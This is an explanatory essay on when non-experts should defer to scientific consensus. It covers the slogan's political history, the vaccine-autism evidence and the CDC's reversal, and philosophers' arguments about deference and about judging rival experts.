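# "Believe the science": when to defer to scientific consensus, and when deference becomes scientism

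## What an appeal to "the science" asks people to accept

The slogans "believe the science", "trust the science" and "follow the science" are appeals to science, meaning calls to accept a claim or a policy because science, or scientists, support it. Politicians, activists and health officials have made such appeals about climate change, stem cells, vaccines and the Covid-19 pandemic. They usually mean a scientific consensus, which is very wide, though rarely unanimous, agreement on a claim among the scientists who study it. Most people cannot check such a claim for themselves, so the appeal raises the old philosophical question of when it is reasonable to believe something on another person's word. It also raises a political question, because the people who make the appeal often want others to accept a policy as well as a claim.

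### The history of the slogan

The phrases are too ordinary to have a clear first use, but they had entered American presidential politics by 2004. In June of that year John Kerry, soon to be the Democratic nominee, told a crowd that Americans deserved "a president who believes in science" and promised that science would guide him, "not ideology" (*Remarks in Denver, Colorado*, 2004). Much of the speech was about research funding, but Kerry also wanted to lift the barriers to stem cell research. He tied the phrase to stem cells again five weeks later in his *Address Accepting the Presidential Nomination* (2004). The American dispute over stem cells was largely about the moral standing of human embryos, which no experiment can settle, so even then the slogan implied a moral judgement.

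Physics Today's *Clinton says "I believe in science" in acceptance speech* (2016) interpreted Hillary Clinton's line at the 2016 Democratic convention narrowly, as acceptance of the consensus on climate change, in contrast to Donald Trump, who had called global warming a hoax. The day after Trump won, a Wisconsin woman named Kristin Garvey made the first "In this house, we believe" yard sign by hand. The Henry Ford museum's record *"In this House, We Believe:" Yard Sign, 2020* traces how the signs spread. On the version that Deseret News (2021) transcribed, "Science Is Real" appears between "No Human Is Illegal" and "Love Is Love". In that list, the phrase doesn't refer to any particular scientific claim and mostly shows which political side the household is on.

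Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, gave the phrase more content. In place of prepared remarks, the *Testimony of Greta Thunberg* (2019) to two committees of the US House of Representatives consisted of a United Nations climate panel report on 1.5 °C of warming and a short note asking members to "unite behind the science" and then take action, which she did not specify. British ministers went further, promising from late February 2020 that their response to Covid-19 would "follow the science", but by late summer they said only that they were "listening to" it (Ball, 2021, *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society*). On his first day in office, in January 2021, Joe Biden issued an order making it his administration's policy "to listen to the science". The same sentence of the order also includes holding polluters accountable and creating well-paying union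 jobs.

By then the slogan's opponents had slogans of their own. Popik, in *'Trust the Science' is a euphemism for 'Trust the System'*, dates that saying to a tweet of April 2021, which a T-shirt company later popularised. In May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told Fox News that "trust the experts" was a function of totalitarianism and religion, as Latin Times reported in *RFK Jr Ridiculed for Condemning Trust in Experts* (2025). Yet Kennedy's own government also appeals to science. The same month Trump signed an order titled *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which cites falling confidence in scientists and a "reproducibility crisis" in research. The columnist Faye Flam (2022), in *'Follow the science' is a slogan, not policy*, had already noticed that people on both sides of the mask debate wanted to appear pro-science.

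Critics object to the slogan for different reasons. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society at Harvard, told the news site Grist that it treats many disciplines as if they were one. Many lines of research together show that the climate is warming, but a single line may not. Darrick Evensen, of the University of Edinburgh, objected in the same article that the phrase makes it seem that nobody has any value judgements left to make. Skeptic's *Who Should You Trust?* goes further and doubts the agreement itself, because scientists with the same training and the same journals may share the same errors. The word "science" is also ambiguous. *'Following the science'*, a study of tweets by Belgian politicians and experts during the pandemic, found that they used it to mean a status, the product of research, and qualities such as neutrality.

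### Four things the speaker may want

Someone who appeals to "the science" may want people to accept a settled finding, a single study, the word of an official or institution, or a policy. Vaccination provides a clear example of each. A person can reasonably trust one of them a great deal and another hardly at all, so it helps to ask which one the speaker means.

The finding that childhood vaccination does not cause autism is about as settled as findings in public health get. Researchers in several countries have compared children who had the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) with children who did not. Anders Hviid's team in Copenhagen, for instance, followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010 and found no more autism among the vaccinated. The evidence is most extensive for MMR and thinner for some other infant vaccines, which is a reason to be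 exact about which claim one is trusting, but not a reason to suspect the other vaccines. The finding is trustworthy because separate teams, using different data and methods, had many chances to find a link.

The scare began with a single study. In 1998 The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published a paper in which Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues described twelve children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms. The parents or doctors of eight of them connected the onset with the MMR vaccine. The paper had no comparison group, so it could not show whether such children were more common among the vaccinated. Ten of the thirteen authors withdrew the suggestion of a link in 2004, and The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010, after the British medical regulator had found Wakefield dishonest. But for some years a parent who refused the MMR vaccine could point to a peer-reviewed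 paper (one that other scientists had vetted before publication) and say, accurately, that she was going by published science. The science writer John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Everyone, Even Jenny McCarthy, Has the Right to Challenge "Scientific Experts"*, remembers a journalism student who thought reporters should simply pass on "the facts" from peer-reviewed journals, but the Wakefield paper is a good reason for them to do more than that.

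An institution can change its position when the evidence has not changed. The website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, used to state that studies show "no link" between vaccines and autism. In November 2025 the agency rewrote the page, which astonished its own scientists, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). The new text described the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, reported that it still did so after further changes in July 2026. No discovery prompted the reversal. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, found that after more than a year Kennedy's own research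 effort had produced no evidence of a link. Anyone whose rule was to believe the CDC would have had to change their mind about autism without any new evidence.

A vaccine schedule, which lists the shots children should have and at what ages, is a policy. In January 2026 the US government changed its schedule to resemble Denmark's. According to Techdirt, a Danish official pointed out that Denmark has free health care for everyone and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it does not vaccinate against. Two countries could agree on every fact about a vaccine and still sensibly differ over whether to recommend it, because the benefit depends on how common the disease is and how quickly a sick child sees a doctor. How much cost and inconvenience a given reduction in illness is worth is a separate, nonmedical question. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued the government over its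 changes, and Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) describes their first victory. The ruling rested on the law governing how agencies make decisions and did not assess any vaccine.

In August 2026 Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines anyway, and the order's title again contained the words "gold standard". The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own schedule, which *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) describes as based on continuing review of the latest scientific data. A parent who wants to follow the science therefore finds that both the government and the academy claim to follow it.

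Policies can still be criticized on factual grounds. Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism, and to the extent that his order depends on that belief, the evidence counts heavily against the order. But a true finding never establishes a policy by itself. In *Deference to Experts*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip describes an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads but has no special expertise in weighing the risk of infection against the disruption of a child's education. Someone can accept everything she knows about the virus and still oppose the school closure she recommends without being "anti-science" in any useful sense.

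### Why an expert's word is evidence

A reliable person's word is evidence in the same way that a thermometer reading is. Logic textbooks list the appeal to authority among the fallacies, and it does fail as a proof because experts can be wrong, but most evidence falls short of proof. First-order evidence is evidence about the question itself, such as the autism rates in the Danish records. Second-order evidence is evidence about who believes what, how reliable they are and how they came to agree. Deference relies on second-order evidence, because it means believing something on the word of a better-placed source rather than assessing the evidence oneself. Worsnip notes that some early defenders of deference described it as believing without evidence. He thinks they used the word "evidence" too narrowly, since a reliable speaker's assertion of a claim makes it more likely to be true.

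How much more likely depends on a ratio. In the standard rule for updating beliefs (Bayes' theorem),

odds after hearing the expert = odds before × (chance that the expert says yes if the claim is true ÷ chance that the expert says yes if it is false).

Suppose an expert gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether the claim she is judging is true or false. She is then nine times as likely to say "yes" if the claim is true as she is if it is false. After hearing her "yes", a listener who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should think it 90 per cent likely, but one who thought it 1 per cent likely should move only to about 8 per cent. This is why one professor's word is not enough for an astonishing claim. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and outsiders seldom know the real one.

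The formula also shows that a statement is not evidence if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true, because the ratio is then one and the odds don't change. This is the problem with the rewritten CDC page. The old wording deserved weight because the agency's scientists had read the studies and would probably have written something else had the results been different. If officials changed it for reasons unconnected with any study, a reader learns almost nothing about autism from the change. The dismay of the agency's scientists is second-order evidence against the new text. Worsnip distinguishes between an expert as anybody with the public status of an authority and an expert as somebody with a reliable record of being right. After the rewrite, the CDC was still an expert in the first sense.

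Kennedy's attack on trusting experts has a respectable precedent in the motto of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, *nullius in verba*, "take nobody's word for it". This is a good rule for a scientist working on her own problem, but neither she nor anyone else can follow it for the rest of science. Katie Couric Media's *Don't Trust the Experts?* replies that Kennedy confuses authority with consensus. This is partly right, since wide agreement that researchers have reached by checking one another's work is much better evidence than someone's title. But an outsider who believes the consensus is still taking somebody's word. Horgan, a critic of deference, admits to using consensus and credentials as a quick way of deciding what to take seriously. They guided him correctly on cold fusion, the late-1980s claim of nuclear fusion at room temperature, which scientists at leading institutions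 could not reproduce. They would have misled him in 2014, when Stephen Hawking endorsed a supposed detection of gravitational waves from the early universe that turned out to be mistaken.

### Scepticism, denial and dogma

A person who defers can still be a sceptic. Sceptics base their beliefs on evidence, whether about the claim itself or about the experts who assert it, and can say what would change their minds. In denial and dogma, beliefs don't change with the evidence. Denial is refusing to accept a well-supported claim, and dogma is refusing to give one up or even question it.

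The more usual definition of science denialism is based on what a person rejects. *On allegations of invasive species denialism* defines it as rejecting the well-supported facts and concepts beneath a consensus, but notes that it can be hard to distinguish from criticism, particularly when the critic comes from another discipline. Critics of accepted science have sometimes been right. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* gives the example of lobotomy, a harmful operation that earned a Nobel Prize. A better test is therefore whether a belief responds to evidence, not whether it agrees with the majority, though this is harder for an outsider to judge.

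*Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*, by the blogger Mary Pezzulo (2026), quotes the CDC's reason for its new wording, which is that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism. Pezzulo replies that science has not ruled out her riding Godzilla to the supermarket during the Trojan War either. A study can show that any effect must be smaller than a certain size, but it cannot show that the effect is exactly zero. Someone who insists on having every possibility excluded is therefore in denial, however reasonable the wording, because no result could meet that condition. A sceptic asks for something researchers can supply, such as a large study of one particular infant vaccine, and says beforehand what result would be convincing.

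People can hold true beliefs dogmatically too. In 1999 American health officials withdrew their recommendation of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, after reports linked it to a rare bowel obstruction in infants. People who thought vaccines were safe because of the safety data had reason to change their minds about RotaShield. Someone who kept defending it because vaccines are "science" would have been dogmatic, even though they were right about nearly every other vaccine on the schedule. This kind of dogmatism is one thing critics mean by scientism, or exaggerated deference to science.

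Several kinds of evidence bear on how much deference an appeal to science deserves. Philosophers have argued over when to defer, whom to defer to, and what scientism is. Mathematicians and economists have modeled when agreement signals truth. Other researchers have counted scientists' opinions, searched the historical record for overturned theories, and repeated published studies to see how many replicate. Detailed case reports cover the pandemic and industries that paid to create doubt about scientific findings, while surveys and experiments measure how the public reacts to being told to believe the science.

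## Why non-experts defer, and how far they should

An expert's word is evidence, but a non-expert still has to decide how much weight to give her own opinion. She may have read about vaccines, noticed something in her own children or found an apparent flaw in the official argument. Some philosophers think she should weigh these reasons alongside what the experts say, while others think she should disregard her own reasons on a question the experts have studied.

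### Scientists depend on trust too

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine checking any one of these beliefs, but life was too short to check them all. Because he had struggled with freshman calculus, he doubted he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. He concluded that people who insist on thinking for themselves about everything end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who defer.

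Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 sightings of "charmed" particles. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and one group spent about 60 more analysing a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. None of the 99 could have revised the theory if the results had required it, because they were all experimentalists. Hardwig added that most footnotes in a scientific paper are appeals to authority.

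In a second article, in 1991, Hardwig called the knowledge that people get in this way "blind". Kappel (2014) explains in *Believing on Trust* that some of the reasons supporting the belief are ones the believer does not have and only thinks somebody else has. The alternatives seemed worse to Hardwig, because anyone who denies that this is knowledge must say either that nobody knows anything in a field with too much evidence for one person, or that people can know things while ignoring most of the best evidence. He had earlier suggested another way out, that a community can know something none of its members knows. A scientist also usually cannot check the honesty of a colleague in another speciality, so science has "no alternative to trust, including trust in the character of its members".

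Hardwig's word "blind" is too strong. Goldman (2001) notes in *Experts* that Hardwig first wrote "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualification. A listener who cannot assess a claim often knows something about the speaker. If a stranger in the street asserts a difficult theorem, knowing whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old gives the listener second-order evidence.

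Hardwig himself accepted that such evidence can justify a refusal to defer. A layperson may have reason to think that an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These charges matter more coming from her than from another expert, who can test the argument and ignore the motive. But in Hardwig's view, she cannot overrule the expert on the subject itself. She can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is good.

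### The case for setting one's own opinion aside

Michael Huemer's *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) compares three ways of responding to a public controversy: adopting the opinion of most experts, assessing the evidence oneself, or suspending judgement. Huemer thought that assessing the evidence, which professors usually recommend, is usually a mistake. Few people would advise a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself. Someone who studies the evidence and agrees with the experts is no more accurate than if she had simply deferred to them, and if she disagrees, she is probably wrong.

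Huemer also doubted that professors believe their own advice. Suppose a student who has passed a critical thinking course thoroughly studies a hard ethical question and announces the answer. Hardly any professor would adopt that answer on the student's word. But if the student's critical thinking is too unreliable for the professor to trust the result, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

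A simple calculation shows the strength of the case. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time and a layperson 65 per cent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the layperson does equally well on the questions the expert gets right and on those she gets wrong. On average, 100 questions will divide like this:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
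|---|---|---|
| Layperson right | 58.5 | 6.5 |
| Layperson wrong | 31.5 | 3.5 |

The expert and the layperson disagree on 38 questions, and the expert is right on 31.5 of those, or 83 per cent. The layperson gets 90 answers right if she always defers, but only 77.5 if she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had made the same point in his work on political authority, in a passage Lackey quotes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Raz imagined giving an authority's view extra weight but still sometimes overruling it. He would err as often as the authority when he followed it and as often as before when he did not, so he would do best never to overrule it. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In her view, called preemption, an expert's word replaces a non-expert's own reasons and is not weighed alongside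 them. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time, while people vary their guesses to match the proportions, which would make them right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

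Deferring is the layperson's best policy in the 90/65 example whether or not the two people's errors are independent. If they are, the expert is right in 31.5 of the disagreements and the layperson in 6.5. The difference is 25 however their errors overlap, because it equals the gap between 90 and 65. But the two success rates must apply to the questions at hand, and an expert may do much worse outside her speciality.

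The example also assumes that the layperson cannot tell which disagreements she is right about. Lackey points out that following an expert except when one knows the expert is wrong would beat always following the expert. Suppose the layperson feels certain in five of the disagreements and is right in four of them. If she overrules the expert only in those five, her score rises from 90 to 93. If she feels certain in ten and is right in four, it falls to 88. The exceptions help only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements where she feels certain, and few people have kept records that would show whether they are. Huemer rejected the compromise of giving one's own impressions a little weight because he expected people to overrate them.

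The calculation supports deferring but not preemption. When the expert and the layperson agree, they are right 94 per cent of the time, and when they disagree, the expert is right 83 per cent of the time. So the layperson's opinion should never change her answer, but it should change how sure she is. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) raises a related problem for Zagzebski. A person may already agree with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons, and it seems odd that she should then have to replace her reasons.

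Grundmann gives a better argument for the view in *Preemptive Authority*. In practice, a layperson's evidence is rarely independent of the expert's, because the expert has usually considered it already. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not, which conflicts with her everyday experience. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and he weighed it with far more skill. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice. Grundmann compares her to someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on some red-looking objects, and so no longer has reason to think they are red based on their appearance, however vivid it is.

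Grundmann's argument applies only when the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the same evidence permits more than one rational answer. A parent who has read newspaper summaries of the vaccine studies meets these conditions, because the epidemiologists have read the studies, but a parent who has seen a symptom that her child's doctor has not seen fails the first. Grundmann also concedes that when a layperson has only weak, second-hand evidence of someone's expertise, her own reasons may keep some of their force. Much of the public's evidence about scientists is of this kind, so preemption is more plausible as an ideal than as an everyday rule.

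### When an expert says something absurd

If an expert's word replaces all of a listener's own reasons, as preemption requires, it is unclear how she could reject anything the expert says. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, and replies that the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can only reach that conclusion by weighing the advice against what she already knows about pills, which preemption rules out. In Lackey's more realistic example, a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. Many people in closed communities would keep trusting a pastor who said this, and preemption would make it rational for them to believe him.

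Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails, but he keeps preemption and accepts a stricter result. A listener may reject an absurd claim for reasons outside the expert's field, such as knowing that other experts disagree, or being in pain when a doctor with a brain scan tells her that she is not. But she must not reject a claim just because it sounds absurd, since true claims often do. For example, if someone adds 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and lifts it evenly, the gap beneath it is 1.9 metres (12 divided by 2π), though most people expect it to be too small to notice. The gap would be the same on a planet of any size.

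Worsnip replies that the possibility of absurd testimony is a much weaker objection to trusting a consensus than to trusting one expert. It is hard to imagine the great majority of real experts agreeing on something obviously absurd, and if they did, it isn't clear that a layperson should refuse to believe them. This seems right, because one doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills has probably made a slip or a joke, but thousands of doctors would not all make the same slip. However, the reply assumes that the people who agree are real experts, and a cult member also finds that everybody she respects agrees with the leader.

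Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, as jurors do. Jurors listen to expert witnesses, often on both sides, and then reach their own verdict on all the evidence. A person who does this keeps her other evidence, which she will need if she loses faith in the expert. The proposal works less well for people who cannot assess the evidence at all, because below some level of competence a person's own judgement only adds random error. Worsnip argues that untrained people make a mistake when they try to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet, even if they get the right answer.

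In *What type of deference to science do we owe each other?*, Mikkel Gerken (2023) proposes a middle position he calls "appreciative deference". A layperson accepts what scientists tell her because she recognises them as credible on that subject, and she does not abandon it because of a gut feeling or because her neighbours disagree. In return, scientists should say how strong their evidence is, so that she can be about as confident as they are. This protects people from believing too much as well as too little.

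### When experts are divided

On many questions, such as whether gun control is desirable, experts have no consensus. Huemer argued that laypeople should then suspend judgement rather than make up their own minds. If well-informed people who have spent years on a question cannot settle it, the question is probably very hard, and an amateur is unlikely to do better. Arithmetic supports his view, because when experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, and as a group they have done no better than chance. A layperson who is right 65 per cent of the time in general has no reason to expect that rate on a question that half the specialists get wrong.

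Huemer did not say how large a majority makes a consensus. He thought it depended on how much a person minds being wrong compared with having no opinion. Suspending judgement isn't always possible. A patient whose doctors disagree about an operation must still either have it or not, and Hardwig admitted that she may have to decide on some basis that isn't rational. She may be able to find out which doctor is more trustworthy, but Worsnip warns against choosing the experts who hold the view she already liked.

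Huemer allowed one exception. A layperson may do better than experts who are biased and have not seriously tried to assess the arguments. But she needs evidence that people like her are less biased than the experts, not just evidence that experts can be biased.

### The rationalist dispute over modesty

Bloggers have had a similar argument in the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in better reasoning that grew up around the website LessWrong. The site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, defended something close to the reverse of preemption in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He argued that an expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to believe what good arguments support, so the expert's reputation adds little once a listener can follow the argument. Before the first aeroplane flew, anyone judging by reputation would have trusted the eminent physicist Lord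 Kelvin over the Wright brothers, who made bicycles. The Wrights' calculations were a better guide for anyone who could follow them, and were unnecessary for anyone who saw the plane fly.

Yudkowsky added that the expert's authority never becomes completely irrelevant, because experts are more likely to know of evidence against an argument that a listener has not heard. With that addition, his position is compatible with Grundmann's, because they have different listeners in mind. Yudkowsky's listener has nearly all the expert's evidence and can judge it, while Sara has little of Einstein's evidence or skill. Most people are much more like Sara when it comes to climate models or vaccine safety.

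In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky asked when an outsider can expect to do better than established institutions, and answered by looking at incentives. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. Central bankers have no comparable reward for being right. Yudkowsky had agreed with some economists that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and when the bank changed its policy and the economy improved, he took this as support for his view. He would let a non-expert depart from the consensus if she could explain why the people able to correct the error had no reason to do so. But nearly every institution has some bad incentives, so a person who wants to disagree can usually find such an explanation. Yudkowsky recommended making predictions and bets to find out how often one is right. He was also siding with some experts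 against others in the case of Japan, which is much safer than disagreeing with all of them.

The physician Gregory Lewis argued for the opposite policy the same year in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. Epistemic modesty means giving one's own opinion no more weight than the same opinion from someone equally able. Lewis thought that on most issues people should pay hardly any attention to which view they find persuasive and adopt an idealised consensus of the experts. He distinguished between what seems true to a person "by my lights" and what she believes "all things considered". A modest person can find an unpopular argument convincing, and say so, while still deferring to the experts. Lewis made some allowance for people with evidence the experts have not seen. But someone who merely thinks she has found a decisive argument should ask why it has not persuaded the experts, who have probably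 heard it before.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from his own experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found him convincing. He then found Velikovsky's critics equally convincing, and then the replies to those critics. Alexander realised that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he went back to believing the historians. He deferred in this way mainly on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about, and continued to trust his own reasoning elsewhere.

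Alexander's rule is the most useful of these for most people, because they can test it on themselves. Anyone can read the best case on each side of an unfamiliar dispute and notice whether they agree with whichever they read last. Yudkowsky's test requires a good understanding of how an institution works, which is often itself a kind of expertise.

### Mill's worry about a deferential society

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that societies need people who challenge accepted opinions. Philosophers have since turned this into an objection to general deference, and Worsnip sets it out. Many views that were once the consensus turned out to be false after somebody challenged them. Agreement is also weaker evidence when people have copied their views from one another. And people who always defer may never learn to reason well, so they have to keep deferring.

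Society benefits from dissenters, but that doesn't give a particular person a reason to disbelieve a particular claim. If the evidence suggests that a vaccine is safe, the benefits of dissent don't make it less safe. One person's deference also does little harm to inquiry, because the damage comes only when a great many people defer. Worsnip notes that some philosophers think the rationality of a belief depends on its consequences for knowledge, but even they disagree about whether the effects of everyone deferring should count against one person who defers.

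Lewis's distinction also removes much of the conflict. A scientist can spend years testing a hypothesis she thinks has only a one-in-ten chance of being true, because the discovery would be valuable. Science needs people who will investigate and argue for unpopular ideas, but they don't have to believe them. Mill's worry is a more serious problem for politicians and health officials who tell a whole population to believe the science, because they, unlike a single listener, can affect how many people keep asking questions.

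## How a non-expert can judge rival experts

The arguments for deference assume that people can tell who the experts are. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a person pretending to be one. Deciding which expert to trust without being an expert oneself is called the novice/expert problem. It is hardest when two seemingly qualified people contradict each other, for example when one doctor tells a parent that vaccines cause autism and another says they don't.

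Goldman framed the modern debate by distinguishing objective expertise, which is real expertise, from reputational expertise, which is the public status of an expert. Worsnip draws the same distinction. Objective experts know far more truths about their subject than most people do, and can use what they know to answer new questions. A novice can easily learn about someone's reputation, but she needs to know whether the person deserves it. She can't find out by checking the expert's main claims, because most of them are "esoteric", Goldman's word for statements whose truth a novice can't judge. He suggested five other sources of evidence, and hoped only that they would sometimes justify her in trusting one expert more than another.

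### Goldman's five sources of evidence

A novice listening to experts argue may not know whether their points are true, but she can notice when one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thought this was some sign of greater knowledge. He had less confidence in quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing much. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom he cites, warned that an impressive manner is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for it, as in American courts. Reading the exchange instead reduces the influence of delivery, though a false rebuttal can still be well written.

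A non-expert can also check statements from professional societies or reviews of the research to see which expert more colleagues agree with. People can fake agreement by collecting signatures from anyone with a degree. Real agreement can also be weak evidence, as when a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so the number of experts matters only if they are at least partly independent of one another.

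Other people have often judged the experts already. Universities award degrees, medical boards grant licences and academies give prizes, and a novice can look these up in a few minutes. Real credentials in the wrong subject, or from a body that exists to hand them out, are a bigger problem than forged ones. A whole profession may also certify skills it lacks. As an example, Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had many credentials but doubtful expertise.

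Experts' financial and other interests are often easier to discover than their errors. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 per cent of those with drug company funding did. Suppose that the two groups studied equally good drugs, that the nonprofit studies were all correct, and that the few unfavourable company-funded studies were correct too. Then 38 of every 100 drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion, but the company-funded studies gave one to only 5. Learning that a company-funded study did not criticise a drug should therefore raise someone's confidence that the drug is good only slightly, from 62 per cent to about 65 per cent (62 out of 95). The companies may have studied better drugs, in which case part of the gap would not be due to bias. Experts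 can hide payments, and a novice will find it even harder to notice a bias that everyone in a field shares.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence of all. He pointed out that a claim that only experts can assess at first can become easy for novices to check later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know what is wrong with her car can tell whether it starts after the mechanic has worked on it. Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train and recommend. But a quack can publicise his successes and leave out his failures, or take credit for curing colds that would have cleared up anyway. Novices often can't get the record at all. A juror,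 for example, has no chance to research the witnesses. Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### Anderson's optimism

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was much more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She worried about democracy, because voters who cannot tell which scientists to trust cannot responsibly judge policies that depend on science. But she argued that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can easily work out which ones to trust.

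Anderson's citizen first ranks each speaker's expertise on an eight-level scale. Laypeople are at the bottom, scientists from other fields rank below those trained in the field, and active researchers and leaders of the field are at the top. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, faked data or quotations taken out of context. She also considers whether the speaker is answerable to other researchers. People fail this test if they avoid peer review, withhold their data without good reason, promote crackpot theories on other subjects, or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. Finally, she checks whether the trustworthy experts agree, using surveys of the research, surveys of the experts and statements by leading scientific bodies.

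Anderson illustrates the test for repetition with someone who says that there are no fossils linking one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier simply repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this isn't a reply. But the test works only against careless opponents. Anderson concedes that if the denier had falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the listener could not have faulted him on this test.

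To show how easy her method is, Anderson searched Google for "global warming" and followed links from the Wikipedia article. She soon found reasons to discount the Oregon Petition, which claimed the signatures of 31,072 people who rejected the consensus on climate change. Only about 1,400 of them claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, and when Scientific American sampled 30 of those, it found one active researcher. A report distributed with the petition imitated the layout of a prestigious journal, including a fake volume number.

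This was easy because reporters and Wikipedia's editors had already done the hard part, which they have not done for every dispute. In 2015, for example, Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority approved trials of Ebola vaccines, and the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences objected that one of them was unsafe. Both sides had well-qualified scientists, and because the two bodies spoke as institutions, there was often no individual to place on Anderson's ladder. Most people heard about the dispute from newspapers and the radio, amid rumours that the trials would spread the disease. Parliament suspended the trials and later allowed them, but they never took place.

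### Applying the tests to vaccines and autism

These methods should work better for the dispute over vaccines and autism, because journalists, courts and scientists have documented it for more than 25 years. A parent might compare Andrew Wakefield, who started the scare, with Anders Hviid, who led a large Danish study that found no link.

Watching them argue would not help her much. Wakefield is a fluent speaker who directed a documentary about his claims in 2016, and his supporters can offer what looks like plenty of evidence. *Vaccines and autism* (2026), from the blog The Logic of Science, describes online lists of papers that supposedly show a link, and notes that few people examine them carefully. The blog is pseudonymous, so a reader cannot place its author on Anderson's ladder either.

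Checking whether each side answers the other is more useful. On its rewritten page, which Pezzulo quotes, the CDC complains that a possible link has been "ignored by health authorities". A parent can find out that this is untrue without understanding statistics. In 2004 a US Institute of Medicine committee published a review that discussed the papers reporting a link and explained why it did not believe them. People who still cite Wakefield's 1998 paper without mentioning that The Lancet retracted it also fail Anderson's test.

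Agreement among experts strongly favours Hviid. Medical societies and health agencies in many countries have concluded that vaccines do not cause autism, but the CDC, where many American parents would look first, no longer says so. Anderson's method relies on official statements that appear near the top of a search, so it can fail when a government changes one for political reasons. A parent would have to compare several agencies to notice that the CDC is the exception. She should also avoid counting the same source twice. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* is the same story that Seitz and Armour wrote for KFF Health News, so finding it on both sites counts as one report.

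Credentials also favour Hviid, but less clearly. He is an epidemiologist, the relevant speciality. Wakefield trained as a surgeon and studied bowel disease, so he was qualified in a different field, at least until British regulators struck him off the medical register in 2010. Kennedy, the health secretary, is a lawyer and so is on the bottom rung of Anderson's ladder, although his position makes him one of the most prominent voices on vaccines in the world. Seitz and Armour also say Kennedy's research into the causes of autism is taking place behind closed doors, which counts against it on Anderson's test of openness to other researchers.

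The journalist Brian Deer revealed that lawyers preparing a case against the makers of the MMR vaccine had paid Wakefield. His fees eventually exceeded £400,000, and he had also applied for a patent on a rival measles vaccine. But someone determined to suspect Hviid can point to a financial interest too, because his employer, a Danish public health institute, made some vaccines until it sold that business in 2017. A secret fee from one side in a lawsuit is much more worrying than a salary from such an institute, but neither Goldman nor Anderson provides a scale for comparing them.

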